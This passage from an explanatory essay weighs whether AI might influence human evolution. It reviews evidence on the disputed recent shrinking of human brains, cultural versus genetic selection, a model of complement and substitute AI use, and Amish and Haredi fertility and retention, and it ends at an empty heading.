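DeSilva and colleagues use the date of the decline in brain size to argue against other explanations. Human bodies began to shrink about 50,000 years ago, and the loss of 5 kilograms of body mass would account for only 22 millilitres of brain, less than a fifth of the decline. Some researchers think that people domesticated themselves by removing very aggressive individuals, but those researchers date this to 80,000 or even 300,000 years ago. Writing appeared about 5,000 years ago, closer to the date of the decline. Brains use a lot of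 energy, so if groups could store knowledge and make decisions well together, people with smaller brains might save energy without losing much.

The team's comparison with ants gives this explanation mixed support. Among some fungus-growing ants, species with larger colonies have smaller brains, but in other comparisons of ant species, those with larger colonies have larger brains.

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) dispute that the decline in brain size happened at all. More than half of the skulls in the data came from the past 100 years, and only 23, from places as far apart as Algeria, England and China, came from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Complex societies arose at different times in different places, so a fair test would look for a decline at a different date in each region.

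Villmoare and Grabowski removed the apes and earlier human ancestors from the data and used one average per century instead of individual skulls. They found no significant change in the trend over the past 300,000 years or the past 30,000. They also ran a significance test that the original study had not reported. It used the full data and did not support a change 3,000 years ago either. They conclude that human brain size has been "remarkably stable".

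DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, reply that averaging by century gives one unusual skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They also removed a nineteenth-century collection that its owner had used to promote white supremacy, and added more skulls from the disputed period. *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the last ice age, about 11,700 years ago, averaged 1,458 cubic centimetres, compared with 1,304 for recent people. A separate collection of 5,288 skulls from 122 populations gives a higher modern average of 1,349, still 109 below the ice-age figure.

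This is good evidence that brains are smaller now than in the ice age, but weaker evidence about when they shrank, because a comparison of two averages cannot date a change. The 2023 paper reports a significant difference between skulls from before and after the 3,000-year mark, but a decline 8,000 years ago could also produce that difference, since the older group would still include all the large ice-age skulls. The recent date has some independent support from the anthropologist Maciej Henneberg, who studied about 14,000 skulls and dated most of the loss to the past 3,000 years. Shared knowledge is a much less convincing cause if the decline began before writing or large states.

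Later work has not settled the matter. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* reports that brain size increased faster in *Homo sapiens* and other late human species than in earlier ones, but this result concerns long-term trends within species and does not test the past 3,000 years. A mathematical model in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* produces a decrease of only about 20 grams, about 180,000 years ago, long before writing existed.

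Even if the decline is real, domestic animals are a reason to doubt the explanation. The 2023 reply notes that the brains of cattle, horses, llamas, pigs, rats and guinea pigs have also shrunk in the past 10,000 years. Written records can't explain the change in these animals, so something else, such as diet, disease or selection for tameness, might have affected people as well.

Pigs also show that changes in brain size need not be genetic. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* compares 92 skulls and finds that domestic pigs have brains 18% smaller than those of wild boars, a smaller gap than the 30–40% reported earlier. Wild-born boars raised in captivity had slightly larger brains, perhaps because they ate better. Diet could similarly have changed human brain size without selection, and we can't tell from a skull's volume which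 of the two was responsible. Pigs that returned to the wild in Australia did not regain the brain size of wild boars. If AI did cause human brains to shrink, they might stay smaller even after people lost access to it.

### Selection against memory, or no selection for it

A smaller brain does not necessarily have a worse memory. Brain size correlates modestly or not at all with most mental abilities, according to *Cognitive Archeology and the Attentional System*, a review of attention in human evolution. Smaller brains alone are therefore not enough to support the prediction that people will lose memory.

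When AI takes over a mental task, selection for the ability to do it may stop, but this does not by itself create selection against that ability. Suppose that parents who forgot where to find water in a drought used to lose more children. Once they can look it up on a phone, forgetful parents lose no more children than anyone else, so selection for memory stops, which biologists call relaxed selection. Selection against memory would require people with good memories to leave fewer surviving children than people with poor ones.

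Selection against memory would lower average memory ability by h²S in each generation. Under relaxed selection, only new mutations would push the average down, because they damage a complex ability more often than they improve it. People's memories would gradually become more varied, and the average would decline very slowly. Humans lost the ability to make vitamin C in a similar way. Their distant primate ancestors got plenty from their food, so a broken gene for making it did them little harm, and everyone now has the broken version.

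Suppose unopposed mutations lowered average memory by 0.001 standard deviations per generation. A loss of 0.3 standard deviations would then take 300 generations, or 8,400 years. If selection acted against memory as strongly as it acted on height in the earlier example, the same loss would take 280 years.

In *Pan-Evo*, which treats biological evolution and the development of technology as one process, Sherwin (2024) gives two reasons why selection might act against parts of the brain that AI makes unnecessary. A large brain uses energy, and a large head makes birth more dangerous. Both disadvantages once mattered a great deal, but they are now smallest in rich countries, where food is plentiful, caesarean sections are available and people use AI most.

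Selection on a trait must also exist before AI can relax it. In a country where almost every child survives, a forgetful adult may already have as many children as one with an excellent memory. An AI assistant that remembered everything would then make little difference to selection on memory, however much it changed daily life.

Villmoare raises a more basic objection in Advanced Science News' *No, the human brain did not shrink*. He sees no reason to expect selection for smaller brains, because people's survival depends on solving complex problems. This argument is stronger for the past than for a future with capable AI. If AI could solve most of those problems, survival would depend less on people's own ability to solve them. People would still need to judge whether to trust its answers, which could favour mental abilities other than memory.

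### Thousands of generations or a hundred

Sherwin thinks even direct selection for smaller brains would be extremely slow. Gene variants that are now harmful, such as those for small brains, are usually rare and recessive, so changing their frequency much could take thousands of generations. At 28 years per generation, 2,000 generations would be 56,000 years.

Sherwin gives no calculation for his estimate, but it is reasonable for the kind of variant he describes. A recessive variant affects only people with two copies. If a variant makes up 1% of the copies of a gene in a population, only about one person in 10,000 has two. Even if those people had 10% more surviving children than everyone else, the variant would take about 920 generations to rise from 1% to 10%. With a 1% advantage, it would take about 9,200.

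Much of the delay occurs because the variant is recessive. If one copy gave half the advantage of two, a variant with the same 10% advantage would rise from 1% to 10% in about 50 generations, because selection could also act on people with one copy, who far outnumber those with two.

Brain size depends mostly on a large number of variants with small effects, many of them common. A variant that makes up half the copies of its gene adds about 25 times as much variation to a trait as an equally powerful one at 1%, if each copy adds the same amount. Selection can therefore change the trait faster by acting on differences that already exist throughout the population than if a rare variant had to spread first. Small changes in the frequency of hundreds of common variants add up to a noticeable change in the trait, as in the textbook simulation where each variant rose only from 50% to 54%.

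The breeder's equation can be used to estimate how much selection the disputed decline in brain size would have required. A loss of 100–150 cubic centimetres is about one standard deviation, and 3,000 years is about 107 generations, so the average would have had to fall by 0.009 standard deviations per generation. If h² was 0.3, the selection differential would have been only −0.03. Weak selection in a constant direction could therefore produce a genetic decline of this size in about a hundred generations. This calculation does not show that such a decline happened, but Sherwin's estimate cannot rule it out. Ware (2025), in *How AI could influence the evolution of humanity*, which introduces a podcast interview with Brooks, similarly describes AI's influence as working over thousands of years.

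### Small compared with what?

Brooks concludes that the genetic effects will probably be small compared with AI's effects on culture and its immediate effects on people's lives and happiness. The gap could be very large. Suppose half of a population uses an absorbing AI feed heavily, and the others have 10% more surviving children because they spend more time with their partners. The selection differential for avoiding heavy use is about 0.05, the same as for integrated people with a 10% advantage. If the correlation between avoiding heavy use and good attention control is 0.2, selection on attention control is a fifth as strong, or 0.01.

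If heritability (h²) is 0.3, average attention control would improve by 0.003 standard deviations per generation. After 280 years, the average person would have better attention control than about 51% of people at the start. The lost sleep, the time apart and the smaller families would all begin in the first generation.

Brooks does not think this makes the genetic question trivial. AI engages friendship, intimacy, communication, trust and intelligence more deeply than other traits, and these are among the qualities people value most in one another, so a slow change in them could eventually matter a great deal. But the feed in the example would have to keep affecting births for centuries, and within a few years parents could stop giving it to their children, schools could ban it or users could tire of it.

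## The view that selection will act on culture rather than genes

Some researchers think learned practices now solve most human problems before genes can respond. For example, parents and schools could deal with an absorbing AI feed long before genes for better attention control became noticeably more common. In their view, the selection that matters most is therefore among practices and among the groups that share them.

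The main statement of this view is *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, the preprint of a paper that *BioScience* published in 2025. Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, both at the University of Maine, argue in it that culture is replacing genes as the main way people inherit adaptations to their surroundings. They do not discuss AI, but their argument would apply to it as it does to any technology that people learn to use from one another.

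### Why learned practices change faster than genes

Waring and Wood divide the breeder's equation by the generation time, G:

ΔZ = h²S/G

ΔZ is the change in a trait per year instead of per generation. For genes, G is the average age of parents when their children are born, usually between 20 and 30 years. For culture, it is the average time between learning something and passing it on. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, put this at anywhere from seconds to decades. Suppose h² is 0.3 and S is 0.1 standard deviations in both cases. If G is 28 years for genes, genetic change shifts the trait's average by about 0.001 standard deviations a year. If people pass on a practice after one year, cultural change shifts the average by 0.03 standard deviations a year, which is 28 times as fast.

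The other two terms can also be larger for culture. Heritability in this version of the equation covers whatever people inherit by learning, and teachers can raise it by correcting learners' mistakes. S can be larger because children can choose whom to learn from, such as the best cook in the village, but cannot choose their genetic parents. Inventors can also work towards a solution, whereas mutations arise at random.

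The comparison is only rough, because cultural influence often runs in both directions. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* gives the example of two colleagues developing a theory. One suggests an idea, the other drafts a paper, the first finds a flaw and the second changes the argument. Neither is the other's cultural parent, so there is no simple way to count their cultural offspring. A long conversation with a chatbot can work the same way. A short generation time also doesn't guarantee useful change, since a false rumour can spread through a town in an afternoon.

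Genes limited culture for much of prehistory. Stone tools barely changed for nearly 2 million years, and archaeologists suspect that early humans lacked the inherited capacity to learn and improve on anything more complex. Later, genes and culture reinforced each other. For example, dairy farming gave an advantage to people who could digest milk as adults, and the genes for this ability spread along with dairy farming.

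Waring and Wood think humanity has recently entered a third stage, in which culture usually "preempts" genetic adaptation. For example, people who cannot digest milk can now take lactase pills or drink something else, so the condition is unlikely to reduce how many surviving children they have. Wood says in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* that cultural evolution is much faster than genetic evolution.

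### What culture leaves for genes to do

Preemption can itself cause genetic change. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died. Waring and Wood note that daughters born this way are more likely to need the operation themselves, so relaxed selection can make a population more dependent on hospitals over generations. An AI service that compensated for an inherited difficulty could likewise make a population more dependent on that service.

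Culture can also change too slowly to prevent genetic selection. In its report on the paper, the news site ScienceAlert points out that medicine can now cure plague, but the fourteenth-century epidemic left a mark that geneticists can still detect in the survivors' descendants.

In a commentary, Waring and colleagues (2021) argue that culture can lower the heritability of traits, which would weaken the genetic response to whatever selection remains. Stulp and colleagues expect heritability to rise as living conditions become more uniform. Both could be right about different cases, because heritability is the share of variation in a trait that comes from inherited genetic differences. If those differences contribute 3 units of variation and everything else contributes 7, heritability is 0.3. If AI tutors gave all children much the same education and reduced the 7 units to 3.5, heritability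 would rise to 0.46. If the tutors helped some children far more than others and increased the 7 units to 14, heritability would fall to 0.18. The same selection differential would produce a genetic response about 2.6 times as large in the first case as in the second.

Waring and Wood consider the worldwide fall in fertility to be perhaps the strongest evidence that culture is preempting genetic inheritance. Long schooling and demanding careers have spread widely even though people who pursue them tend to have fewer children, which shows that cultural selection can spread practices that lower fitness. But the fall in fertility is much weaker evidence that genetic selection has lost its importance, because the fall has been uneven, and some religious and low-technology groups still have many children. A custom of small families could even create genetic selection for temperaments that lead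 people to reject it, as could an AI assistant's advice to delay childbearing.

In the university's statement, Waring asks whether a person's life depends more on their genes or on the country they live in. For health and income, the country may well matter more. But fitness depends on how many of a person's children survive, and people in rich countries generally live longer but have fewer children. Waring and Wood also accept that genes still have a very large role in human traits and that the transition they propose is far from complete.

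### How selection acts on groups

Waring and Wood's second claim is that culture shifts selection from individuals to groups, because many of the practices people depend on, such as running a hospital or a sewer system, work only if a whole group maintains them. Cultural group selection occurs when a practice spreads because groups that have it do better than groups without it.

A group's practices can spread through growth, when its members have more surviving children and found new settlements, as early farmers did when they spread into Europe. They can also spread through conquest, when the group replaces or absorbs another. Migration spreads practices when people move to a more successful society and adopt its customs. Imitation spreads them when people copy their more successful neighbours without moving.

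These routes have different genetic effects. Growth spreads a group's genes along with its customs, and conquest may do so too. Migration mixes genes as people move, while imitation can change a society's customs without moving any genes at all. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who developed much of the theory of cultural evolution, think immigration now produces far more cultural change than conquest, according to Hawks, in *How much was migration a creative force for culture change?*

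A practice can spread by group selection even if it harms the people who follow it. Early farmers were less healthy than their foraging ancestors, but organised and well-armed farming states still spread across most of the world. Group selection of this kind requires groups to differ enough from one another. Biologists measure the difference with F_ST, the share of the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mixture and 1 if each group is uniform and different from the others. A harmful practice spreads if its benefit to a group's average success is more than (1 − F_ST)/F_ST times its harm to the individual. The benefit must be more than 99 times the harm when F_ST is 0.01, but only more than nine times when F_ST is 0.1.

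Surveys suggest that neighbouring groups differ about ten times as much in culture as in genes, which makes group selection much more plausible for culture than for genes. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects group selection. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich replies that it is a useful modelling tool for separating the parts of a selective process, such as the extinction of groups in war and migration towards richer places. This defends the method well but doesn't establish how strong the process is in practice. Groups may also behave differently because their circumstances differ rather than because they have inherited different customs. Copying successful people can also undermine cooperation. In laboratory games played for money, players who could copy the highest earners often became less cooperative, because the highest earners were the most selfish.

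Other critics accept that selection can act on groups but doubt that human groups last long enough to become evolutionary units. The biologist Stephen Stearns argues that migration and trade may have stalled the transition, and Eörs Szathmáry considers human groups too short-lived. Waring and Wood reply that groups can remain culturally distinct while their members intermarry. For example, when the Kuba kingdom formed in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, genetic mixing increased among the peoples it united.

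Waring and Wood propose two indices to track the transition. T_P is culture's share of the differences between people, divided by the combined share of culture and genes. T_ω is the share of variation in fitness that lies between groups. Both would approach 1 as the transition neared completion. They have not yet measured either index for humanity as a whole, so their view that humanity has entered the third stage is a judgement based on examples.

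Group selection can matter even when T_ω is low. In the earlier example of two religious communities with their own AI matchmakers, T_ω would be only 0.06 if the standard deviation of family size within each community were 1.2. The community with larger families would still grow from half of the combined population to 81% in five generations.

### How AI takes part in culture

In *Machine Culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues use the title phrase to mean culture that machines generate or mediate. They argue that AI affects all three parts of cultural evolution by producing new ideas, passing on existing ones and influencing which ones people adopt.

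Their clearest example of AI producing new ideas comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The quality of professional players' decisions had hardly changed since 1950, but it rose suddenly after the match. Players copied some of the program's strategies and also began to make moves unlike either the program's or those of earlier players, so in this case AI increased variety among people.

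Chatbots pass on culture when they answer questions that people might otherwise have asked a parent or teacher. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that this could preserve documented knowledge more faithfully, but could also amplify the biases in it. Recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, can influence which ideas spread directly, by suggesting a book that people with similar tastes have liked, or indirectly, by suggesting someone to date, follow or work with.

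*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture, and lists its effect on cultural diversity among the open questions. That effect matters for group selection, which depends on differences between groups. If people everywhere learned from the same few chatbots and F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups, fell from 0.1 to 0.05, a practice that harms individuals would need a group benefit more than 19 times the individual harm, up from nine. If each society had its own AI systems, trained on its own writing and rules, the differences between groups might grow.

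### Complement and substitute use

Selection among learned practices can favour one that helps each person who adopts it but holds everyone back in the long run. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to explore whether this could happen with AI. They distinguish "complement" users, who ask AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, from "substitute" users, who hand most of the work over. For a school essay, a complement user might ask for ideas and a substitute user for a finished essay.

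The model extends one that Henrich published in 2004. In each round, everyone finds the most skilled person available and tries to copy them. Most people fall short, by a typical amount called the copying error, α, while β measures how much results vary. If results vary enough, a few learners surpass the person they copied, and everyone copies the best of them in the next round. Skill can therefore keep rising even though most copies are worse than the original.

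Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the copying error and the spread. In their main comparison, complement use reduces error by 20% and spread by 5%, while substitute use reduces each by 50%. The supplement gives starting values of α = 1 and β = 0.5 for a population of 1,000, from which the effects of each kind of learning follow:

| Way of learning | Error, α | Spread, β | Average learner's skill, relative to the person copied | Expected gain in the best skill per round if everyone learns this way |
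|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0.5 | −0.71 | 2.74 |
| Complement | 0.8 | 0.475 | −0.53 | 2.76 |
| Substitute | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.36 | 1.37 |

The fourth column is −α + 0.577β, and the last is −α + β(0.577 + ln N), where N is the number of people. Substitute users do best on average when everyone copies the same person. But a population of only substitute users improves half as fast as one of complement users, because it produces fewer exceptional results for others to build on.

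People in the model also copy one another's way of using AI. Each person meets someone at random and is more likely to adopt that person's approach if that person is more skilled. With the settings of the main comparison, the chance is 50% if the two are equally skilled and 88% if the other person is ahead by 0.2. Since substitute users are more skilled on average, their approach spreads. Both kinds of AI use displace learning without AI, but substitute use also displaces complement use. Universal substitute use is the only stable outcome in a population without groups. Once everyone has adopted it, a few people who use AI differently cannot spread their approach.

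To compare the long-term effects, Zhong and colleagues simulated populations that started with 10% complement users or 10% substitute users, with nobody else using AI. They ran each simulation 100 times. The substitute populations had higher median skill at first, but the complement populations overtook them after 18 rounds of learning. A round has no fixed length, so 18 rounds could represent 18 months or 180 years.

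Complement use has only a tiny advantage over no AI in the table. If it reduced spread by 6% instead of 5%, its gain per round would fall to 2.72, below the figure without AI. The model therefore supports the claim that substitute use is harmful in the long run much more strongly than the claim that complement use is beneficial.

Spread is especially valuable in large populations, because the best of many attempts is further above the average than the best of a few. At one point in the supplement, Zhong and colleagues write that losing spread harms larger populations less, but their formula and simulations both indicate that it harms them more.

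### How separate the groups have to be

Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 people into three groups. One started without AI, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. People could learn skills only from their own group, but they could copy how anyone they met used AI. A group of complement users could therefore become more skilled than the other groups, and outsiders who met its members might adopt their approach. This is group selection by imitation, which doesn't require any group to die out or have more children.

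Complement use became dominant only when the groups were fairly isolated. In one example with three groups of equal size, each person met members of their own group 85% of the time and people from the whole population, including their own group, the other 15%, so about 10% of meetings were with outsiders. Complement use became dominant in this example, but substitute use took over when the researchers removed the groups.

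In a more systematic test, with 100 runs at each level of isolation, complement use spread through the population only when people reserved more than about 90% of meetings for their own group, leaving fewer than 7% with outsiders. At lower levels of isolation, complement use sometimes became more common by chance, but substitute use later displaced it. Hawks reports an estimate that even among Australian hunter-gatherers, 14% of marriages were between members of different tribes. Marriage differs from copying a work habit, but the figure suggests that such isolation would be hard to maintain among people connected by the internet.

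These thresholds come from a systematic test that used different values from the main comparison, where the error reductions were 20% and 50%. In the test, complement use reduced error by 20% and spread by 50%, while substitute use reduced them by 30% and 75%. If the starting values were otherwise the same, a group of 333 complement users would improve only about a third as fast as a group without AI. The boundaries would then protect the less harmful use of AI, even though people would learn faster without AI. For the 85% example, the paper gives the same 20% error reduction for both kinds of use. This would remove the individual advantage of substitute use, so one of the figures may be a misprint. It would be unwise to treat either threshold as an estimate for real societies.

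Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organisations and training varied, specialised AI models on different data. Training such models might maintain variety without requiring people to avoid outsiders, but they did not model this. Their simulations assume one general AI system with fixed effects.

Zhong and colleagues chose the size of those effects themselves. Experiments in 2024 and 2025 give some support for the direction, since people who used chatbots for writing or brainstorming produced more similar work. But those experiments measured single tasks, not repeated rounds of learning, and used earlier AI systems. Developers may be able to make the output of later systems more varied. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that AI could make each round of learning faster. On the figures in the table, substitute users who completed two rounds in the time complement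 users took for one would gain 2.74, almost the same as the complement users' 2.76.

The model also leaves out discoveries made by AI, such as AlphaGo's, which gave Go players better examples to copy. Its AI systems only change how well people copy one another. Zhong and colleagues think that AI is more likely to help where there is a clear goal, as in Go, and that heavy use is riskier in open-ended work. If AI could produce original results in open-ended work too, a population might keep improving even if its members' own work became more alike.

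In the model, fitness is skill that other people copy, not the number of surviving children. Using AI as a substitute could therefore spread through a whole population without genetic change, unless how people used AI also affected their survival or how many children they had.

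## The view that selection will favour people who keep AI at a distance

If people who rely heavily on AI have smaller families than people who avoid it, later generations will descend mostly from those who avoid it. This is the opposite of what Rainey and Hochberg predict. It would extend a pattern much older than AI, in which birth rates have fallen as education, careers and mass media have spread. The clearest exceptions in rich countries are religious communities that avoid much of modern life.

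The political sociologist Eric Kaufmann made the best-known version of this case in a 2010 book. In MercatorNet's *Shall the religious inherit the earth?*, an interview about the book, he gives two reasons why religious people have more children. Many are poor and rural, and their families shrink once they assimilate into richer societies. But a few closed groups, such as the Amish, the Hutterites and ultra-Orthodox Jews, have large families even in rich countries and lose few members. At the time of the interview, ultra-Orthodox Jews made up 17% of Britain's Jews but had 75% of the Jewish births.

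The economist Robin Hanson applies a similar argument to the whole world. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, he argues that a group needs both large families and enough insularity to keep most of its children, because global media spread norms that value careers above parenthood. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, he calls Amish-like groups the most likely source of a recovery in world fertility. Such groups limit cars, phones, the internet and outside schools because these bring members into contact with outsiders. Hanson expects the world's population and rate of innovation to fall, which would make refusing new technology less of a disadvantage for these groups than it is now. He makes an exception for a future in which someone first ends ageing or builds artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities).

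### The Amish and the Haredim

The Amish are a Christian community in North America who travel by horse and buggy. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their number at 421,200. Families average five or more children, and at least 85% of children join the church as young adults. The college says the population doubles about every 20 years, but its figures for 2017 to 2026 imply a doubling time of 22 years. Growth in the latest year, about 2.5%, would imply 28 years, though one year's estimate is weak evidence of a slowdown.

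Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, estimate that Amish women have just over six births on average. They describe the Amish as selective about the modern world. The Amish trade in the market economy and use modern health care, but they avoid smartphones, mass media and education beyond school. Rules differ between congregations. In the national survey that Stone and colleagues used, 44% of people who spoke Pennsylvania Dutch, the usual Amish language, lived in homes without a phone.

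Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, Jews live mainly in Israel. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, count 1.31 million in the country, 12.9% of its population. Haredi women average 6.2 births, compared with 2.3 for other Jewish women. Although about 13.5% of young Haredim leave, the community grows by 3.45% a year, which doubles it in about 20 years. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, give higher figures of 1.45 million people, 6.5 births and 4.2% growth, which would double the community in 17 years. Regev and Miletzky identify Haredim from school and other government records, which they say gives lower numbers than the usual estimates.

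Haredim are less cut off from technology than the Amish. Many carry "kosher" phones without internet access, but according to Cahaner and Malach, 69% of Haredi adults now use the internet in some form, up from 28% in 2008.

People without a phone or an internet connection at home can't use a chatbot there, so these rules limit integration with AI even if they don't mention it. They do not prevent AI mediation, since a hospital may still use AI to read an Amish patient's scan.

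### What happens when more children leave

Suppose a community of 400,000 lives among 340 million other people. Its women have six surviving children each, and 85% of the children stay. Each generation is then 6/2 × 0.85 = 2.55 times as large as the last. With generations of 28 years, the community doubles every 21 years, close to the Amish rate. If everyone else, including people who leave the community, averages 1.6 children and nobody immigrates, the community will have 43 million members after five generations, or 140 years. The table shows how this result depends on family size and on the share of children who stay.

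| Children per woman | Share who stay | Growth per generation | Members after five generations | Share of the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95% | ×2.85 | 75 million | 39% |
| 6 | 85% | ×2.55 | 43 million | 26% |
| 6 | 70% | ×2.10 | 16 million | 12% |
| 6 | 50% | ×1.50 | 3 million | 2.5% |
| 4 | 85% | ×1.70 | 6 million | 5% |

If 30% of children leave instead of 15%, the community ends up less than half as large. It still grows, because a group that gains no converts shrinks only when the share of children who stay falls below 2 divided by the number of children per woman. This threshold is one in three for a group with six children per woman and 80% for a group with 2.5.

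This threshold helps explain which of Kaufmann's forecasts have held up. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a review of the book's predictions, finds that both fertility and retention have clearly fallen among American evangelicals, Hispanic Catholics and Mormons. The Mormon church gained 121,000 new children in 2010 but only 94,000 in 2019. These groups had smaller families to begin with, so they needed to keep more of their members to sustain their growth. The Amish and the Haredim are the review's two main exceptions.

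Kaufmann's forecast was too high even for the Haredim. Marqusee (2011), in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, reports that he expected them to be a majority of Israeli Jews by 2050. Regev and Miletzky project 5.1 million Haredim in 2065 if their fertility stays at 6.2 births per woman, or 23% of Israelis and about 30% of Israeli Jews. If fertility averages 5 births, they project 3.8 million, or 18% of Israelis.

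### Inherited fertility and world population

Selection for larger families could also happen outside closed communities. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (Collins and Page, 2019) applies the breeder's equation to family size. If half of women have one child and half have three, the average woman has two children, but the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children, because larger families contribute more children. The difference, 0.5 children, is the selection differential (S). If heritability (h²) is 0.3, average family size rises by 0.15 children in a generation.

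Collins and Page use the same heritability with generations of 30 years. In their projection, which Hanson summarises in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, world fertility starts to rise again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 births per woman by 2100, which is above the level needed to replace the population. If fertility is not heritable, the projected figure for 2100 is 1.82, which is below that level.

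The result depends heavily on the value of h². The rise in the example would be halved with Henneberg and Rühli's estimate of 0.15 for earlier populations, and would almost disappear with their present-day estimate of nearly zero. The economist Tom Vogl found that the link between parents' and children's family sizes strengthens as fertility approaches replacement, which gives Collins and Page some support, though the link could come from upbringing as well as genes. Collins and Page's most disputed assumption is that the other causes of falling fertility will soon stop lowering it.

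Arenberg and colleagues reply in *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* that birth rates are falling even in groups with large families, and have already dropped below replacement in some of them. They also use a simple model in which some children don't follow their parents' family size. Suppose women from large-family backgrounds average three children, 60% of whom go on to have large families, while other women average 1.5 children, 5% of whom go on to have large families. In the long run, this population shrinks by about 2% per generation. If the 60% were 70%, it would grow by 9%.

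The modelling argument is a good answer to the claim that inherited fertility must eventually restore growth. It matters less for the Amish and the Haredim, who are far above the threshold for growth. At 85% retention, Amish fertility would have to fall to about 2.4 children before the community stopped growing. Whether both groups keep growing depends on whether their families stay large and their children remain in the community.

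### Will the children stay, and will families stay large?

The anthropologists Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran, quoted in a reader's comment on the retrospective, estimate that 18–24% of young Amish used to leave and that 10–15% do now. They suggest a genetic cause for the decline. The Amish descend almost entirely from about 200 founders, and hardly anyone joins them. If the people least suited to Amish life leave in every generation, the traits that suit people to it become more common among those who remain.

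This process could be fast. If staying depended on a single trait, and the 15% with the lowest values left, S would be 0.27 standard deviations, nearly three times the fairly strong pressure in the earlier example of height. With an h² of 0.3, the average would rise by 0.08 standard deviations per generation. But staying also depends on marriage, work and quarrels with parents, so the real figure must be much lower. People who leave can also have children elsewhere, so part of the change is a sorting of genes between the Amish and their neighbours.

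Schools are a more convincing explanation for most of the improvement. The historian Steven Nolt says in Anabaptist World's *Amish population growing and moving* that the share of young people joining the church rose steadily in the 1970s and 1980s, after the Amish set up schools with their own teachers. Two decades is less than one human generation, too short for much genetic change.

The groups' birth rates are less secure. Haredi fertility peaked at 7.3 births in 2003 and fell to 6.2 by 2020, where it has since stayed. Among Sephardic Haredim, whose families come from North Africa and the Middle East, it fell from 6.9 to 5.3. Regev and Miletzky suggest that housing costs, cuts to child allowances and women's more demanding jobs contributed. *Population Growth and Fertility Patterns in an Old Order Amish Settlement* reports that fertility in one Amish settlement fell consistently between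 1924 and 2014. *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) finds that Amish birth rates have tended to rise and fall with the national rate, probably because Amish farms and businesses sell to outsiders, so a recession can affect even a group that shuts out the internet.

Differences within the groups have the opposite effect. The strictest Amish have the largest families, so Nolt expects they could become a larger share of the Amish over the next 20 to 40 years. This would raise the average family size even if no woman had more children than her mother.

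### Depending on the world outside

Communities that limit technology benefit from other people's use of it. Cahaner and Malach attribute the rapid growth of the Haredim partly to modern medicine and living standards. The same is likely true of the Amish, since without modern health care six births would not mean nearly six surviving children. Haredi families also rely on the wider economy. Only 54% of Haredi men are employed, a third of families are poor, and the state supports many of the men who study religious texts full time. Tercatin reports an Israel Democracy Institute estimate that national output could fall by 10% if Haredim do not integrate (*By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*).

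Land may be the tightest limit on Amish population growth. The retrospective notes that affordable farmland is becoming scarce, and predicts that Amish fertility or retention will have dropped by the time they reach 1% of the American population, which is three or four doublings away. A reader of *Bow To Our Future Overlords* similarly objects that 300 million people cannot all live in small rural settlements, and that city life would expose them to the mainstream.

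Hanson accepts that such groups would face obstacles in running a whole economy, but he thinks they are better placed than any competitor. That may be true while they are small, but as they came to outnumber their neighbours, they would have to train their own surgeons and make their own vaccines, and so send some of their children through the long education they now avoid. This would limit Haredim less, because most prefer cities and many Haredi women already have professional training.

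### Does limited technology cause large families?

Troyer (2022), in *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio*, compares five Amish groups and finds that births per woman rise with strictness. The New Order Amish, the most progressive of the five, average 5.76, the Old Order 6.09 and the ultraconservative Swartzentruber Amish 10.42.

However, strict groups differ from others in more than their technology. Within the Old Order alone, farming families average 6.88 births and other families 5.90, while ministers' families average 6.54 and laymen's 5.89. Troyer attributes the first gap to farms needing many hands and the second to ministers being more devout. Both gaps could arise even if phones and computers had no effect on births.

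Stone and colleagues find that fertility rose between the early 2000s and 2020–21 among speakers of Germanic languages in homes without phones. Among Pennsylvania Dutch speakers in general, it rose and then fell. Phones might reduce births, but the difference could also arise if the less strict households were the ones that acquired phones. Those still without phones would then be stricter on average, and their birth rate would rise even if phones had no effect.

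The Haredim provide evidence against a strong effect. Their internet use rose from 42% to 69% over the past decade, while Cahaner and Malach found no substantial change in fertility patterns. The share of Haredi women with jobs has risen from about half in 2002 to 81%, and they still average more than six births. Internet access and paid work are evidently compatible with very large families when a community expects them. However, the figures do not separate filtered or work-related internet use from hours of social media. Studies that compare births before and after internet access arrives are a better test.

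If belief and community keep families large, selection would favour them whether or not people used AI. A Haredi mother who used an AI tutor for her seven children would have the same fitness as a neighbour who taught seven without one. Avoiding AI would spread only along with the community's other customs. Any gene variants that happened to be common among the community's founders would also spread, even if they had nothing to do with technology.

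### How both views could be right

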